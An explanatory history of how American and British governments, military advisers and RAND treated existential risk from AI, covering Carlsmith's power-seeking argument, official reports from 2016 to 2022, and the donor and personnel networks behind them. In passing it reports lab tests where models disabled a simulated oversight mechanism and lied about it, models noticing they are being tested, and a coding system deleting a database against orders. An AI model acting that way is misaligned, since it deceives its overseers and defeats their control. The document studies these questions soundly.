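# How governments, militaries and RAND took up existential risk from AI in the early 2020s

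## What is existential risk from AI, and who was studying it?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or damage humanity's future so badly that it never recovers. A few philosophers and computer scientists worked on the idea for about two decades before governments took much notice. Between 2020 and 2024, the White House, the British government and the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long ties to the US military, all took it up. Critics accused a small network of donors and researchers of steering them.

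### The terms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave existential risk its name, graded risks in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. An existential risk affects everybody and allows no recovery. It would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A permanent world dictatorship would therefore qualify even if it killed nobody, while a conventional world war would not, because humanity could rebuild.

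Global catastrophic risk is a broader category that covers harm on a worldwide scale, even if it does not end humanity. The US Congress defined both terms in law in December 2022. Its definitions, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022), limit existential risk to human extinction, so Bostrom's everlasting dictatorship would count only as a global catastrophe.

Others use "catastrophic" for much smaller harms. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The survey counted $100 billion in damage as catastrophic, and Hurricane Katrina did that much. So a minister who promises to guard against catastrophic AI risk may not be talking about extinction.

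Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks; a superintelligence would far exceed them. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared official definitions of loss of control for the AI testing organisation Apollo Research in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, and found that they vary a good deal. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires only that people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. By that definition, a recent incident in which a coding system wiped a company's database against explicit instructions may qualify. It would not qualify under the definition Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use in *International AI Safety Report 2026*,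 which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Stix and colleagues also note that in US defence documents, "loss of control" has meant an enemy seizing a nuclear weapon, or somebody losing secret information.

### The argument that AI could escape control

Bostrom's 2002 list of ways humanity could go extinct already included "badly programmed superintelligence". In his example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and the machine turns the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked.

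Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, replaced the fable with an argument in six steps. Each step assumes the ones before it, and all of them are to happen by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outdo the best people at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make plans, and that understand what gaining power would do for those plans.
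2. Companies and states have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that sometimes do but look good enough to release.
4. Some released systems do seek power, and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power to the machines.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

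The third and fourth steps rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that money, computing power and not being switched off will probably help a system reach its final goal, whatever that goal is. A planner with almost any goal therefore has a reason to seek them, even without malice. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear meltdown, where contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread. A capable power-seeking system would work against the people who wanted to stop it.

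Carlsmith put the chance of the whole sequence at about 5% in April 2021 and above 10% a year later. An estimate made by multiplying probabilities can change a lot when each one changes slightly. For example, six steps at 60% each multiply to just under 5%, while six at 70% multiply to almost 12% (these are not Carlsmith's own figures).

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the argument fails at instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that power would be useful for many goals but denies that catastrophe follows. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but robbing a bank is still unattractive because Thorstad also cares about fairness and other people. Reaching the fifth step requires showing that AI systems would want power so much, and care about everything else so little, that they would accept the disempowerment of all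 humanity to get it. In a small experiment, Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. GPT-4o rejected the idea of giving everyone tumours to speed up the trials, and gave sensible moral reasons.

The first of these points is a good one and leaves a gap in the argument. The experiment is weaker evidence, because a right answer in a chat does not show what a model would do with tools and a goal. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. These situations were staged, and models that behave this way usually fail in basic ways or get caught. On evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems could not cause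 a loss of control. They also found that models now regularly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes a reassuring test result harder to trust.

Detailed accounts of how AI would cause an existential catastrophe are scarce. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough for a rough estimate of the damage, four of which ended in extinction. Governments have also had to decide what to do without usable probabilities. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* gathered guesses that ranged from 99.99%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, down to "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, said 10% to 20% and called all such numbers gut feeling.

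### What officials often mean instead

Much of what officials call AI risk, including misuse and accidents, does not involve a machine escaping control. If a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a biological weapon, the danger comes from the user, because the model is doing what the user wanted. An accident could involve a military system that mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile and fires. That may kill people and even start a war, but the system is not resisting its operators, who can still switch it off.

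In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents left out a great deal. If AI made it easy to track the submarines and missile launchers that a country relies on to retaliate after a nuclear attack, that country might feel pressure to fire first in a crisis, even if every system worked as designed and nobody misused anything. They called this structural risk. Competition also makes accidents more likely, because a military that fears falling behind will accept a faster but less reliable weapon.

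These dangers differ in how the harm comes about, and they call for different remedies. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes a bioweapon harder to build, and thorough testing makes a targeting system safer, but neither would do much about an AI system that was deliberately evading its overseers. Scale doesn't distinguish the dangers, since an engineered pandemic could in principle also end humanity, and Bostrom listed it alongside superintelligence.

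People in security circles are more comfortable with the word "catastrophic" than "existential". *Catalyzing Crisis*, a 2024 paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains why. Catastrophic risks are nearer and less speculative than existential ones, and many are variants of things the US government already worries about, such as nuclear escalation, biological attack and financial meltdown. Its meaning varies even within a single institute. At an event described in a March 2024 RAND newsletter, one RAND researcher said the biggest AI risk was a "slow-moving catastrophe" that wears down institutions, and another said it was inequality.

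### The research groups and their money

Five groups come up again and again in this history.

| Group | Began | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Berkeley | 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence | Theory of how to make very capable AI pursue the goals its makers intend |
| Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Oxford | 2005; closed in 2024 | Philosophy and forecasting of existential risks, under Bostrom |
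| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Cambridge | 2012 | Extreme risks from biotechnology, climate change and AI |
| Future of Life Institute (FLI), United States | 2014 | Grants, conferences and open letters |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Oxford | 2018, inside FHI; independent since 2021 | How states and companies should handle advanced AI |

The groups studying existential risk from AI were small and closely connected. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped start both CSER and FLI, and Allan Dafoe ran GovAI within Bostrom's institute.

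Many of the people involved belonged to effective altruism, a movement that took its name in 2011 and uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. Part of the movement gives priority to existential risk. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks* sets out the argument that if a life in a hundred years matters as much as a life today, and far more people may live in the future than live now, then even a small risk to all of them outweighs most other problems. Two standard replies are that people may owe more to those already alive than to those not yet born, and that the risks may be so unlikely and so poorly understood that money does more good elsewhere.

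Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, was the largest donor in the field. It grew out of a project that began in 2011, took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014, and became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It paid for much of the research on AI risk, and later for AI work at RAND.

The groups also knew how to organise. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 that led to an open letter on safe and beneficial AI with over 8,000 signatures, and another at Asilomar, California, two years later that produced a set of principles. According to Belfield, experts are more likely to persuade governments when the issue is both pressing and uncertain, when they have access to decision-makers and respected data, when they arrive early,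 while officials still treat the matter as technical, and when they are more united than their opponents. Belfield thought AI researchers met these conditions in 2020. Belfield worked at CSER, so this is an insider's view, and the paper's "AI community" is much wider than the existential risk groups. It includes campaigners against autonomous weapons and biased algorithms, many of whom had little interest in extinction.

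### RAND and other think tanks

A think tank employs researchers to study policy questions for people who make decisions. RAND began as a research project for the US Army Air Forces after the Second World War and became an independent nonprofit in 1948. It does much of its work under contract to the Pentagon and other government clients, and it runs several research centres that federal departments fund. Governments use think tanks to do analysis their own staff lack the time or training for, to get an outside opinion, and occasionally to support decisions they have already made.

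The 2022 law on global catastrophic risk shows how such requests usually reached RAND. Congress ordered the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment, with a report to Congress due within a year and every ten years after that. The department's science directorate and FEMA passed the request to the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which RAND operates. Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) wrote the resulting assessment.

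Think tanks also do plenty of work that no government department commissioned. CNAS, the Brookings Institution and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Georgetown University launched in 2019, rely heavily on grants and gifts, and RAND takes gifts too. Unlike a commissioned study, a donor-funded one is evidence of the donor's interest in a question but not of a department's.

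### ChatGPT and the two public statements

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by CNAS's account it had 100 million users within two months. In March 2023 OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4. Eight days later FLI published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it, along with thousands of others, but the leading laboratories did not pause.

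On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement made no demands, so it was easy to sign, but a politician could also agree with it and do nothing. Still, after it was published, the worry was hard to dismiss as fringe. The public seemed to share the worry too. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same month that CNAS cites, 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future.

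Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) argues that existential risks from AI may be real, but that more urgent harms from AI should come first while researchers' resources are limited.

### Four degrees of official attention

Governments can notice a risk without doing much about it, so it helps to ask how much their attention required of them. A mention in a speech, a strategy or a declaration requires the least. In November 2023, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which refers to "catastrophic" harm from AI but did not bind any of them to act.

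A commissioned study costs more and shows that someone in office wanted an answer. Providing money and staff is more serious still, because a team with a budget keeps working after the minister who set it up leaves. The main example is the AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. The most serious step is to give officials the legal power to make a company disclose, test or stop something, or to punish it for failing to. Stix and colleagues point to a 2025 California law that requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control.

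Each case also needs to be checked for which risk received attention. A large budget for detecting engineered viruses puts money and staff into addressing misuse, but may come with no more than a mention of loss of control. A statute doesn't always create legal powers. On AI, the 2022 act produced a study, and it gave no official any authority over the companies building the technology.

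## How did official documents treat the risk between 2016 and 2022?

In 2016 the US government argued that existential risk from AI should not shape policy. By 2021 American, British and UN documents listed it among the risks governments should monitor. Hardly any of these documents committed money to it, and none gave officials new powers over AI companies.

### The White House report of October 2016

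The Obama White House set out its view of AI in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal departments. White House staff had co-hosted five public workshops that summer, including one in Pittsburgh on safety and control, and a public call for comments had drawn 161 responses.

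The council's technology committee called uncontrollable machines a long-standing subject of science fiction and wrote that long-term worries about a superintelligent AGI "should have little impact on current policy" (p. 8). It agreed with what it took to be the industry consensus that AGI was at least decades away, though a footnote gave expert estimates ranging from 2030 to centuries from now.

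Its main argument was that officials did not have to decide whether the fears were justified, because the government should do almost exactly the same things either way. It should deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already caused, and pay for research on more capable systems.

Many measures are useful whether or not AI poses an existential risk. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute had sent the White House four research topics, which appear in MIRI's selection of the responses, *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. They were how to keep a system behaving as intended when people can check only a little of what it does, how to build a system that does not resist interruption, how to stop a system from finding destructive shortcuts to its reward, and how to infer what users want without asking them. Answers to all four would also help a company that sells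 cleaning robots. Hiring officials who understand AI is similarly useful in either case.

The argument is much weaker on how fast AI should be developed. In the same report, the National Science and Technology Council argued for more federal spending on AI research, which was about $1.1 billion in 2015. It quoted Jason Furman, chair of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, as saying that his biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. Speeding up development is a much worse idea if advanced AI might kill everyone. A government that put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten would also spend far more on the problem than one that put it at one in a million, even if both funded the same kinds of research. A few measures, such as forbidding companies to train systems above some level of ability, make little sense unless the fears are justified.

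The committee had limited its claim to the "near-to-medium term", so it could have replied that bans and speed limits could wait. That reply depends on a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Waiting does little harm if AGI is decades away, but if it could arrive in the time it takes to pass a law and staff an agency, the two sets of policies have to diverge early.

The council did ask for a warning system. It recommended that its own subcommittee track milestones on the way to AGI and report to senior officials, that the government watch progress in other countries, and that industry keep the government informed. Researchers at the workshops had suggested what the milestones might be:

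- a single system that copes with a wide range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot that does all the routine housework a person can do
- one method that does the work of several
- a system that carries what it has learned over to new tasks, for instance from translating English into Spanish to translating Chinese into French or writing poetry in Russian

On a generous reading, two of the three warning signs had appeared within about six years. By the end of 2022 ChatGPT could do all the language tasks in that list, and a single method, training a large neural network to predict text, had replaced separate techniques for translating, summarising and answering questions. The match is loose, because ChatGPT had seen all those languages in training and no robot could do the housework.

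The monitoring recommendations had no budget, and industry participation was voluntary. President Obama expressed a similar view in a *Wired* interview that MIRI quotes. He thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching, perhaps three or five decades away, and trusted later generations to see it coming and "figure it out".

### What people told the White House

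The responses that MIRI reproduced differ sharply. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI rested on the idea that machines could become sentient. But Bostrom and others argued that a dangerous system would need goals and the ability to plan, not consciousness. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, said that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs", and asked officials not to present a speculative risk as a known one.

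The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading scientific society in the field, told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. It also asked for funding to create a discipline of AI safety engineering, and suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of machine decisions in some settings so that people could keep control. This gives some support to the White House's claim that the policies overlap, because it suggests that sceptics about superintelligence could still want substantial government action on control.

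Others were more worried. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wanted public money for systems that learn and follow their users' values, so that researchers could start before serious problems occurred. Andrew Critch of MIRI complained that machine learning researchers lacked the habits of computer security experts, who spend much of their time trying to break their own systems. Manuel Beltran, a respondent from Boeing, saw "dubious benefits and ominous consequences" in AGI.

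MIRI picked these extracts for their bearing on safety and long-term outcomes, so they are a poor guide to what all 161 respondents thought. MIRI was one of the groups most worried about extinction, a concern the 2016 White House report politely dismissed. It still called the result "very promising" because the council had acknowledged the debate and recommended research on longer-term capabilities.

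The National Science and Technology Council published a companion document, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), the same month. Jason Matheny co-led work on it, according to his CSET profile (*Jason Matheny*). He later founded CSET and became president of RAND.

### The JASON study for the Pentagon

JASON is a panel of mostly academic scientists that has advised the US government since 1960. In 2016 the Pentagon's research and engineering office asked it about AGI, and JASON responded with *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017).

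The Pentagon office wanted AGI, or at least the science behind it, because its robots worked well in tidy settings but badly in the messy ones where armies fight. Extinction was not its main concern. But in the last of its four questions, the office cited the open letter from the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico and asked whether people could trust AI agents to do what they wanted. The research groups' organising had put this question on a Pentagon list within about 18 months.

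JASON dealt with extinction on page 3. To most computer scientists, it wrote, claims of existential threats from AI seemed "at best uninformed". The phrase reports other people's opinion, and JASON cited no survey for it, but it went on to defend the opinion with reasons of its own:

- AGI was a small research area, by money and by number of researchers, and its fame was out of proportion to its results.
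- The recent successes of AI came from deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Deep learning advanced one task at a time and might affect AGI "only modestly".
- No machine had long-term goals that it sustained by itself. Here JASON relied on a panel of prominent AI researchers, which had found no imminent threat to humankind.

JASON's favourite examples were games. In 1997 the *New York Times* suggested that a computer able to beat a human Go champion would be a sign of real intelligence. Google's AlphaGo beat one in 2016, and JASON pointed out that the program won by combining neural networks with an enormous search through possible moves, without any breakthrough in general thinking.

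JASON was wrong about deep learning. The technique produced the general-purpose models of the 2020s when it was applied to huge collections of text, and AGI became the stated aim of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. JASON had partly foreseen how this could happen. It printed a street scene with an accordion player and wrote that no machine could discuss whether a passer-by would put money in the player's tip bag. It added that a large enough record of human activity might one day make that possible, and chatbots now answer such questions easily.

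The point about goals has held up better. Companies now sell AI agents that work towards a goal for hours, but people supply the goal, as researchers did in the laboratory tests that Bengio and colleagues describe. Neither the products nor the tests show whether machines form lasting goals of their own, but Carlsmith's argument requires only a system that plans towards some goal, wherever that goal came from.

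JASON weakened its own reassurance elsewhere in the study. Asked about trust, it replied that methods for verifying AI agents were immature, and that deep neural networks fail in ways for which people have very little intuition and even less established engineering practice. The panel was calm because it thought general systems were a long way off, and it offered no method for controlling them if they came sooner.

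The 17 people who briefed the JASON study came from government agencies, universities and Google. None represented MIRI or the Oxford and Cambridge institutes, although one was Stuart Russell, who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. JASON advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on AGI "modest" and to put more into AI that helps people do their jobs. In January 2017, the Federation of American Scientists wrote in a summary of the study that a revolt of robots might be "permanently in the realm of fiction".

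The Dutch defence ministry got different advice the same year from *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense*, a study done with ministry funding for The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies. De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs (2017) reported that most experts expected AGI by the middle of the century, within the period defence planners already had to think about, and that superintelligence would probably follow quickly. They thought superintelligence would call for a fundamental rethink of defence.

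The White House report had cited survey evidence closer to the Dutch view. In a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, half the respondents gave human-level AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040. The evidence in print by 2017 was enough to show that experts disagreed about timing, although a survey co-written by Bostrom may not have persuaded sceptics. Someone could also expect AGI without expecting it to be a catastrophe.

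### "Runaway AI" in an intelligence forecast

Every four years the National Intelligence Council, which does long-range analysis for the US intelligence agencies, publishes a forecast for the incoming administration. The March 2021 edition, *Global Trends 2040*, listed "runaway AI" under the heading "Existential Risks", alongside engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war.

This was a real change from 2016. The council listed the risk alongside nuclear war without debating whether it was a distraction. But the significance of the mention is easy to overstate, since it is only two words on page 65, in the last of eight short items on the broader effects of technology. The council defined existential threats as ones that could damage life on a global scale, which is much looser than Bostrom's definition and would include catastrophes that humanity survives. It also called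 the risks "anthropomorphic", presumably meaning "anthropogenic" (man-made), so the paragraph may not have been edited carefully.

The pages on AI cover jobs, privacy, surveillance and war. A chart there lists AGI's "emergence and capability" as unclear, and the council never explained how runaway AI might come about. For all four dangers, it advised identifying risks and preparing for them in advance, because such events are hard to forecast and expensive to guard against.

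In its acknowledgements, the National Intelligence Council thanked 26 scholars and other experts for comments and reviews of early drafts. They included Matheny and a "Jeff Alsott", almost certainly Jeff Alstott, who later worked at RAND. RAND is also among 14 organisations that did research or commissioned assessments. So people who cared about catastrophic risk from AI had a chance to comment, but this doesn't establish that any of them supplied the phrase, since the list also includes specialists in subjects as distant as religion and economics.

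The forecast did not, and could not, lead to any funding, office or duty. The council stated in its foreword that the forecast did not represent the coordinated view of the intelligence agencies or US policy, and that the council does not advocate policies.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Matheny was a commissioner, as CSET noted when the White House hired him in 2021.

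The commission's final report, also from March 2021, is mostly about staying ahead of China. The commissioners wrote that advances in more general AI could bring leaps in capability and new risks. They wanted the United States to monitor these advances and invest in keeping AI systems in line with its goals and values. This is close to the White House position of 2016, with more stress on what would now be called alignment.

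The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence asked Congress to keep doubling federal funding for non-defence AI research until it reached $32 billion a year in 2026. That would seem sensible to anyone who thought the United States might lose a race to China, but anyone who feared losing control of the technology would want to know how much of the money was for safety. Congress adopted many of the commission's proposals in later defence bills, mainly those on research, staff and purchasing.

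### The UK's National AI Strategy

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) contains the clearest official statement of the risk from this period. In it, ministers told Parliament that the government "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, along with the unforeseeable changes it would bring. "Non-aligned" means that the system's goals do not match human values.

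The strategy named AGI as a distinct risk and made concern about it government policy, which the American documents of that year did not. Earlier in the document, the government took a "firm stance" that it would watch how the technology developed, take the possibility of AGI seriously, and steer AI in a peaceful direction that suited people.

The sentence on non-aligned AGI comes on page 60, in the last topic before the closing section on next steps. In their foreword, the two responsible ministers, Kwasi Kwarteng and Nadine Dorries, promised "the most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world" and did not mention long-term risk. The government also said its first focus was the effect of existing systems.

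The strategy gave the Office for AI, an existing government team, the job of coordinating an assessment of long-term AI safety and risks across departments. Within six months, the government was to set up ways to look for emerging AI safety problems. Over a year or more, it was to work with the security services, the military and leading researchers on how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". The Ministry of Defence published its own AI strategy in June 2022.

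These tasks on long-term risk went slightly further than mentioning the risk, because somebody had to do them, but the UK Government had set them for itself and could drop them. It reported more than £2.3 billion of public investment in AI since 2014, for purposes such as health care, self-driving vehicles and doctoral training, but gave no figure for these tasks.

The British government's main outside adviser on AI was the AI Council, a group of experts from industry, universities and the public sector. In January 2021 the council published a roadmap with 16 recommendations, the central one that Britain should have a national AI strategy. This explains why the government produced a strategy, but not how AGI came to be included in it.

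Two existential risk researchers, Ord of the Future of Humanity Institute and Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, issued a joint statement praising the government for recognising the need for "rigorous thinking on the longer term challenges" of AI. Their praise shows that they liked the wording, but it is not evidence that they wrote it.

References to science fiction roughly show how official attitudes changed. In 2016 the White House used the term to distance itself from fears about AI. In 2021 the British government conceded that AGI "may seem like a science fiction concept" but added that concern about it was not confined to the fringes of the field. Two years later, when the government was setting up an organisation to address such concerns, its *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* quoted the wartime codebreaker I. J. Good, who thought it sometimes worthwhile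 to take science fiction seriously.

### The United Nations and the House of Lords

In September 2021 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, published *Our Common Agenda*, a set of proposals for reforming international cooperation. He wanted governments to do more to identify extreme, catastrophic and existential risks, and proposed a regular UN report on global risks. He also called for regulation to keep AI in line with shared global values. These requests were not binding on member states.

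A House of Lords committee also discussed AI in *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a report published in December 2021 after a year-long inquiry into how the British government plans for disasters. The committee criticised the government's risk assessment process for handling unlikely but very destructive events badly, and gave AI as one example among many. Its members included Martin Rees, the astronomer who had helped to found Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

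The Lords asked for a new Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a government chief risk officer. Ministers did not create the office. Their December 2022 resilience framework instead promised a head of resilience, who would deal with emergencies in general.

The pandemic probably did as much as progress in AI to bring this vocabulary into government. Covid-19 had just shown that an event planners considered unlikely could severely damage the world economy, and the National Intelligence Council called it the most significant global disruption since the Second World War. Officials looking for the next such event found that existential risk researchers had already drawn up lists that included AI. This explanation fits the UN, Lords and intelligence documents well, but it fits the British AI strategy less well because that document was about AI anyway.

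In December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which gave the US government a legal duty to address such risks.

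## Who moved between existential risk research and government?

Few people moved from existential risk research into government before 2024, but some who did reached senior posts, most notably Jason Matheny in Washington and Jade Leung in London. Other officials whom critics place in the same network came from outside the field. They had worked at CSET, a Georgetown think tank with the same main donor as the research groups, and in government they dealt mostly with China and computer chips.

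### Jason Matheny

Matheny started out in public health. He was working on an HIV prevention programme in India when he heard that scientists had built the polio virus in a test tube, and he began reading about the dangers of biotechnology. According to RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), he kept coming across the name of Andrew Marshall, a former RAND researcher who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Matheny emailed him, and Marshall invited him to Washington.

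Matheny later became director of research at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. *Reducing the risk of human extinction* (Matheny, 2007) weighed extinction risks by the future lives at stake, as effective altruists do. Its worked example was the cost of stopping a giant asteroid. *How can we reduce the risk of human extinction?* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Matheny, 2008) returned to the subject, starting from fears that a new particle accelerator would create a black hole.

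Jason Matheny's official biographies don't say what his job at Oxford was about. *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), which he filed with a House committee, lists Oxford University as his employer before he worked in intelligence, as does CSET's biography of him.

In 2009 Matheny joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, to work on detecting biological weapons. He later ran its Office of Anticipating Surprise and oversaw an experiment in which tens of thousands of ordinary people forecast world events. He became IARPA's director in 2015. The next year he and Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation chaired the task force that drafted the federal AI research plan. The National Science and Technology Council made safety and security one of the plan's seven strategies.

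The White House wrote in October 2016 that worries about superintelligence should have little impact on policy, even though someone who had published on human extinction was already helping to plan the government's AI research.

Matheny left IARPA and founded CSET in 2019. He joined the Biden White House in March 2021. CSET listed his titles at the time as deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, National Security Council coordinator for technology and national security, and deputy director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He left in June 2022 and became president of RAND in July, after its trustees considered more than 200 candidates.

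A month later he told RAND's interviewer that he hoped to be remembered for "reducing the risk of human extinction by .00000001 percent or greater". The figure is partly a joke, but it fits the 2007 paper. A reduction that small would save, on average, less than one of the eight billion people now alive, so it would justify a career only if future generations also count. His other stated priorities, helping democracies compete with autocracies and halting the decline of facts in public life, were more conventional for RAND.

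In September 2023 Matheny also joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board of the AI company Anthropic. Politico reported this a month later in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. A RAND spokesman told Politico that RAND had checked the seat for conflicts of interest and that Matheny had no financial stake. He left the trust that December. He was still RAND's president in October 2026 (RAND, 2026).

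### CSET and its money

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch CSET under Matheny. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* argues that governments would face growing demands to act on AI, and that their decisions would depend on the quality of their advice. The foundation thought that people in national security paid too much attention to staying ahead technologically, and too little to accidents and structural risks such as arms races.

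Open Philanthropy also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and lead to premature regulation. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the foundation created CSET to get AI regulated, although it may have changed its mind by 2023.

It also worried that Matheny might leave, in which case it would have to "reconsider" its support. He left two years later, and the support grew. In 2021 CSET announced a $42 million increase, which brought its total funding for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million. The grant records for that year show slightly more. Open Philanthropy recommended $8 million in January, and *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, from Tuna and Moskovitz's own foundation, Good Ventures, lists another $38.92 million in August. CSET also had a few smaller donors. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records $2 million in November 2019 for a programme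 on AI and cybersecurity.

Open Philanthropy named seven members of CSET's founding team besides Matheny, and only one of them, Helen Toner, came from the existential risk community. The others included a former CIA expert on Chinese technology, a former chief analytics officer from the Department of Homeland Security, and a former chief judge of the military's appeals court. Toner had been an analyst at Open Philanthropy and had then lived in Beijing, studying Chinese AI as an affiliate of GovAI. She is now CSET's executive director and has influenced government from outside it.

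One of CSET's three founding goals was to prepare staff and students for "key roles within the policy community". By 2021 it had more than 50 full-time staff, and former employees worked at the National Security Council, at the White House science office and in Congress. Matheny explained why he thinks this matters in *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, an interview with Schneider. He quoted the Washington saying that "personnel is policy" and attributed most of the difference between good and bad projects to who works on them.

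### Officials who worked on China and chips

Tarun Chhabra worked in government before CSET existed. He served on the National Security Council staff from 2015 to 2017 and had been a speechwriter at the Pentagon, according to *Tarun Chhabra*, a biography from ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. CSET's *Tarun Chhabra* adds that he helped run a Brookings project on China's growing influence. He returned to the National Security Council from 2021 to 2025, where he coordinated technology competition with China and led the development of export controls, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. His link to existential risk research is that he was once a senior fellow at a think tank that shared a donor with the field.

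Ben Buchanan's case is only partly similar. He was a Georgetown academic whose first book was about cybersecurity between states, and he directed the CSET programme that Hewlett helped to fund. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ben Buchanan* lists him in the White House for all four years of the Biden presidency, first on the National Security Council and later as special adviser for AI. Legal Tech News' *Former White House Special Adviser* (2025) dates the second post from June 2023 to January 2025 and quotes him as wanting the United States to have AI's security applications "before China does, full stop". But in that post he was also responsible for coordinating the administration's work on AI in general, as the Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan* notes, and that work included safety.

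An official's support for export controls on chips is weak evidence of what that official thinks about the risk of extinction from AI. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* describes a small White House team that moved early on export controls because of scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve predictably as developers use more computing power. Anyone who accepts this finding has a reason to keep advanced chips from China. People who fear losing control of AI also have a reason to care about chips, since governments can count and restrict them far more easily than software.

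Jeff Alstott worked in the Biden White House alongside Matheny and then, like him, went to RAND. Politico called him a well-known effective altruist. In April 2023 he emailed a proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, and wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet and stressed that it was not a RAND report. A RAND spokesman said the proposal was unfinished. That September Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about existential risks from AI, with an emphasis on biological weapons.

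### How an IPA appointment works

Buchanan entered the White House through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, other governments and some nonprofits. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel office, explains the procedure in OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*:

1. An agency finds someone it wants, who must have worked for their employer for at least 90 days in a career position. Universities are eligible employers. Most nonprofits need a certificate from a federal agency, and one certificate is good for the whole government.
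2. The agency and the employer sign a written agreement that covers the duties, the length of the assignment, the pay and the ethics rules. The employee has to consent, but OPM does not have to approve.
3. The two organisations divide the cost. The agency can pay all of it, some of it or none. OPM's guidance is that whichever side benefits more should normally pay more.
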